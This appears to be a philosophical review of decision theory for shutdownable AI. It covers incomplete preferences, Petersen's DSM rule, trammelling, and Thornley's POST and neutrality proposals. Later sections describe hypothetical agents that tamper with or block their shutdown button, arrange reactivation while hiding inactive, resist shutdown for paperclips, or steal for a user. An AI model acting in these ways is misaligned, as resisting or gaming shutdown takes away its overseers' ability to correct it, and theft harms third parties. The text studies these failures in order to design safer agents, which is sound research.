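Petersen follows Bradley in representing an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of such functions, and assumes that its probabilities are precise. So his agent strictly prefers the sweetened gamble, and DSM excludes the unsweetened one if both are available. DSM also excludes any plan that another beats state by state, since the beaten plan does worse in expectation too. Under uncertainty, DSM therefore protects the agent against more than sure losses and missed sure gains. If the agent turned down the sweetened gamble, it wouldn't be passing up a sure gain in the ordinary sense, because after seeing the coin it wouldn't prefer what it had missed to what it got.

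Francis and Gustafsson reject one possible defence of Statewise Maximality, which is that an agent may defer to its better-informed future self, and that self won't prefer the sweetened outcome. They reply that such deference can't hold in general. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. The agent knows that it won't be indifferent between their outcomes after the toss, but it should still be indifferent between the gambles beforehand.

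Their direct argument combines transitivity with the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets an agent comparing two gambles ignore any state where both have the same outcome. C is something worse than both the egg and the album in every respect the agent cares about. They assume that the agent doesn't mind which side of a fair coin brings A and which brings C, and likewise for B and C. They then consider three equally likely states.

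| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | C | B | A |
| G₃ | B | C | A |
| G₄ | B | A | C |

Each step down the table only swaps C with A or B, so the agent is indifferent between neighbouring gambles and, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄. Both give C in state 3. If we ignore that state, the agent must be indifferent between getting A in state 1 with B in state 2 and getting B in state 1 with A in state 2. It is therefore also indifferent to switching the heads and tails outcomes of the unsweetened gamble. The sweetened gamble is better than the switched one on both heads and tails, so it must be better than the unsweetened one too.

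The weakest premise here is probably the Sure-Thing Principle, a close relative of independence. Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes completeness, so it can't support the principle for agents with incomplete preferences. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that independence conflicts with Negative Dominance if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. Under Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper rejects independence.

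Francis and Gustafsson would rather give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that offers a choice between a fixed package of $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and vacation linearly would prefer the fixed package to the gamble, though they might not prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. That preference seems reasonable, and Petersen's way of valuing plans would support it.

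Opaque sweetening becomes harder for the agent if it can choose after the coin lands. Suppose it will hold A after heads and can swap it for B+, and will hold B after tails and can swap it for A+, which gives it four plans.

| Plan | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never swap | A | B | (3, 2) |
| Always swap | B+ | A+ | (4, 3) |
| Swap only on heads | B+ | B | (4.5, 1.5) |
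| Swap only on tails | A | A+ | (2.5, 3.5) |

Before the toss, strong maximality excludes only the plan of never swapping, since always swapping is better for both members. But one acceptable plan includes keeping A after heads, and another includes keeping B after tails. An agent that treated the two branches separately could therefore be disposed to keep what it has either way, which is the excluded plan. Petersen stresses that his agent selects plans rather than just outcomes, and here it would have to choose a plan before the toss and remember it.

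## Whether preferences become complete through repeated choice

An agent that avoids dominated plans can look as if it is filling in its missing preferences. In the souring tree, an agent that follows DSM and gives up A must then take B rather than A-, although it has a preferential gap between the two. After enough choices like this, it might behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this shrinking of the permissible options through repeated choice "trammelling", and tries to show in the last part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that it is limited.

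His definition uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the ones they make mandatory, and the ones the agent actually makes. An option is permissible if the choice rule allows it, and mandatory if the rule allows nothing else. Even if an agent takes the egg over the album every day for a year, trammelling starts only when the album stops being permissible.

### Trees the agent can see

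Petersen wrote the argument about known trees with Eric Chen. They begin with an agent that has a preferential gap between A and B and chooses A once. This doesn't oblige it to choose A again. If it knows at the first choice that a second is coming, both choices belong to one decision tree, and every plan through that tree ends in A or B. Neither is worse than the other, so the agent may follow any of these plans.

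In the souring tree, A- was never permissible, because A was on offer from the start. Giving up A therefore removes nothing from the permissible set. Once the agent is on its way to B, an observer can predict its behaviour from a complete ranking with B at the top, but the agent is only carrying out the plan it picked. Petersen and Chen liken the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can tell where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

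If the agent thought a further choice was possible but not certain, the tree contains a chance event, and the agent's plan already includes instructions for it. Petersen acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument and not a theorem. It works if trammelling concerns only what was permissible before the agent chose, but Wentworth disputes that condition.

### Options the agent did not foresee

An agent may also be unaware of part of its tree, giving no credence to the possibility that another choice follows what it takes to be a final outcome. Petersen calls the discovery of such a choice awareness growth, and it can leave any agent with regrets. In the sweetening tree, an agent that thinks giving up A leads only to B may keep A and then learn that it could have had A+. Petersen attributes this mistake to ignorance, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B could also make it.

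Trammelling does not occur when awareness growth brings no new options (Proposition 7). For example, if the agent chooses B over A and then finds that B leads to a second choice between A and B, both are still permissible. The proof uses the fact that an option that is permissible on a menu stays permissible when other options are removed.

New options are harder to handle, and Petersen has to assume transitive preferences to deal with them. For example, suppose Bradley's teacher gives the prize to Carol over Ann, as strong maximality allows, and then learns that she may transfer it to Bob. Ann ranks above Bob, and Bob ranks equally with Carol, so Ann turns out to have been the only acceptable winner, but the teacher can no longer choose her. If the teacher's preferences were transitive, Ann would have ranked above Carol from the start.

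Even with transitive preferences, the agent can lose permissible options. Suppose it takes B over A and then discovers that it can swap B for A-. It has a preferential gap between B and A-, but A- is worse than the A it turned down. Petersen extends DSM to such cases by joining the old tree to the new one, so that the agent never picks something when it knew it could have had something better. The extended rule, Global-DSM, requires the agent to keep B.

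Under Proposition 8, a choice is sure to stay arbitrary when the available options have gaps between them and none of them is strictly worse than any option in the joined tree. To count the options that meet this condition, Petersen sorts options into comparability classes, where the agent can compare two options if and only if they are in the same class. The best option in each class always qualifies, so the choice always stays arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes (Proposition 9).

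Suppose that the agent has a gap between every version of the egg and every version of the album, however much money comes with them. That makes two classes. It has chosen B over A, and one of these second choices then turns up:

| Second choice | Best egg and album so far | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| B or A | A and B | B or A |
| B or A- | A and B | B |
| B or A+ | A+ and B | B or A+ |
| B, B+ or A+ | A+ and B+ | B+ or A+ |

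Only the second row involves trammelling. The gap between eggs and albums remains, and it shows again as soon as the agent encounters an egg at least as good as the one it turned down.

Petersen describes these results as an upper bound on trammelling, but they are easier to understand as a minimum number of options that stay open. According to Corollary 2, the agent chooses arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are class-best options still available. In the second row, that number is one, which guarantees nothing. If the agent has seen A and B and can now get only A- or B-, the number is zero. An agent with a long history might often be in this position, because most options it meets will be worse than the best it has turned down.

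The classes also require comparability to be transitive, and ordinary gaps often violate this. Someone who can't choose between the egg and the album would probably prefer the album to the egg plus a million-dollar debt. They can then compare the egg plus the debt with both the egg alone and the album, but they still can't compare the egg alone with the album. Proposition 9 doesn't apply to this person, though it does apply to an agent whose gaps survive any change to the options, which is the kind Thornley wants to build.

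Petersen leaves out the case where the agent is unaware of part of a tree that also contains chance events. He suspects that including this case wouldn't change the main conclusions. He also doesn't fully characterize choice under unawareness, and notes that nobody has done so satisfactorily for complete preferences either.

### Wentworth's objection

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth says the argument about known trees moves all the trammelling to the first moment. As he understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one of the permissible plans and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. We might not know beforehand which complete preferences it will act on, but he doesn't see why that should be reassuring. Someone working on shutdown cares about what the agent does, and would have no use for an agent that arbitrarily picked a plan in which nobody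 presses its shutdown button and then stopped its operators from pressing it.

Petersen replies that the choice of a plan still doesn't reveal a complete ranking. When offered A, A+ and B, the agent takes A+ or B. Taking B doesn't show that it prefers B to A+, since it might take A+ next time. A complete ranking allows both choices only if the agent is indifferent between A+ and B. But then it would prefer B+ to A+, and would be certain to take B+ when offered A+, B and B+. In fact it might take either A+ or B+, so no single complete ranking predicts its choices from both sets of options.

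He also gives a sequential example. The agent first picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both items. DSM excludes only A with B, because A+ with B+ is better. To permit the other three pairs, a complete ranking that values the items separately would need A ~ B+ and B ~ A+. But that gives

A+ ≻ A ~ B+ ≻ B ~ A+,

which is a cycle.

This is a good answer to the claim that the agent has a complete ranking from the start, but it doesn't remove Wentworth's worry. The agent may take either item second if it took B+ first, but it has to take A+ if it took A first. In that case, anyone who watched only the second choice would see an agent that reliably chooses A+ over B.

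Wentworth then restates the problem in terms of revealed preferences, which an observer would infer from behaviour. To be shutdownable, an agent should refuse to spend resources on getting its button pressed or keeping it unpressed, but to be useful, it should spend resources to get better outcomes within each case. If the agent faces enough such opportunities, its behaviour reveals a gap in its preferences, and no ordinary expected utility maximizer could behave this way. His main question is whether a capable DSM agent in a rich environment would keep that revealed gap.

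Petersen is wary of inferring preferences from choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. Adding a dollar to an option and seeing whether the choice changes isn't foolproof either. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (*Small amendment arguments*, 2025) work out the rationality conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. Petersen still accepts Wentworth's version, with some caveats. He says he has not yet formally described an agent that combines DSM with Thornley's other requirements, so the exchange leaves Wentworth's main question open.

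### Trading through the gap

Another commenter presents the sweetening tree as a series of trades, in which the agent starts with A and is offered B for A, then A+ for B. DSM requires the agent to give up A, so it reliably chooses B over A at the first step because it can then trade B for A+. The commenter worries that an AI might pass through a shutdown to reach a better state of operation, for example by arranging to be reactivated later and then going inactive to avoid detection.

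Petersen answers that the agent may end up with B or A+, and that neither has become mandatory. He is right about the outcomes, but the commenter is right about the first step, which in the shutdown problem might be tampering with the button. The commenter adds that an agent that trades only when it has to will go from A to A+, but will stay at B if it starts there. Such an agent would steer towards the best outcome of the kind it started with, even if that meant preventing a shutdown. DSM allows an agent to trade this way but doesn't require it.

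A commenter raises a more basic objection. Petersen concedes that one can always find some complete ranking to fit a decision after the fact, so why not build an agent with that ranking? In the example with pairs, the ranking could score each of the three permitted pairs 1 and A with B 0. This works only because the scores copy what DSM permits in that tree. A utility function over whole histories, including what was on offer at each point, could do the same in every tree. The resulting agent would be as capable as the original and, since it would do the same things, as safe. The original therefore has no reason to complete its preferences. But the possibility of such an agent does weaken the claim that safe behaviour requires incomplete preferences, unless the preferences are over something simpler than whole histories. Developers could also build a capable agent with complete preferences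 that resists shutdown, but that is a problem about what they choose to build.

### What shutdown requires

Thornley's proposal divides an AI's possible futures by when it shuts down. In the 2025 version, he calls the central condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has a preferential gap between any two of different lengths. Each length is a comparability class, and improving a trajectory never makes the agent prefer it to one in another class.

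DSM doesn't make an agent with these gaps leave its button alone. Wentworth's worry is that the two sides of the gap could trade, with the agent arranging a shutdown where shutdown goes well and preventing it where it goes badly. A small example shows that DSM can require this. A fair coin determines what the agent can achieve, measured on a separate scale for each column:

| Coin | Value if someone presses the button | Value if nobody does |
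|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 1 |
| Tails | 1 | 10 |

If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it half the time on either side of the coin. The agent can, for free, make sure of a press after heads and prevent one after tails. Let a completion of its preferences give av + b to a value v with a press and cv + d without one, where a and c are positive. Interfering on both sides leaves the overall chance of a press at one half but raises the average value from 5.5 to 10 in each column. The gain is

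½ × 4.5a + ½ × 4.5c = 2.25(a + c),

which is positive for every completion. DSM also allows interfering on only one side of the coin. Of these four plans, it excludes only the one that leaves the button alone throughout.

Thornley also needs the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one more likely than another. DSM permits such sacrifices, because they are preferable under some completions of the agent's preferences. The condition, together with POST extended to gambles, implies what Thornley calls neutrality. If one option is at least as good as another for every possible shutdown time, and better for some, the agent takes it, regardless of how the options affect the probability of each time. His example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips.

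| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized the average would resist shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether it shuts down early or late. The argument works only if resisting uses up something the agent values, and Thornley thinks it almost always will.

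He responds to the worry about completion by arguing that money pumps give the agent no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, because it can make a plan and stick to it. Whether philosophers consider this irrational, he says, doesn't matter for engineering. He also expects a competent agent in the real world to give every shutdown time at least some probability. Its real choices are then between gambles that cover the same shutdown times, and he adds conditions that make its preferences over such gambles complete. The gaps matter mainly in training, where they lead the agent to ignore the chances of each shutdown time. On this view, Wentworth is wrong to focus on whether the gaps last, because the agent's neutrality is the property that has to last.

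But neutrality doesn't fully prevent the trade in the coin example. Before the coin lands, interfering looks better to a neutral agent for either shutdown time. Once the coin has landed, interfering looks worse if it uses any resources. Thornley calls this problem managing the news, and replies that the agent would have to bind itself in advance, which takes resources and is often conspicuous. That reply fits awkwardly with his answer to money pumps, because an agent that can stick to any plan has already bound itself. DSM might be the safer kind of resolve here, because after the coin lands, a neutral agent strictly prefers not to spend resources on interfering, and DSM wouldn't require it to act against that preference.

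### The cost of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neutrality requires giving up too much. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where some moves make the game longer. The training rewarded the agents for varying the length of their games. They learned to choose lengths nearly at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose.

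Thorstad objects that the second achievement can hide a loss of coins. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always plays the long game and gets 100. Both get the maximum usefulness score, because the measure compares each game only with the best possible game of the same length. The gap in coins has no upper limit. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

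The same drawback appears when a neutral agent doesn't pick lengths at random. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent tries to increase its user's bank balance. Honest work earns $1 and carries a 1% chance of early shutdown. Theft earns $2 and carries a 99% chance. If the agent survives, it earns another $100 either way. Work brings in $100 on average and theft $3, but a neutral agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whether or not it survives. Thornley replies that its operators can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.
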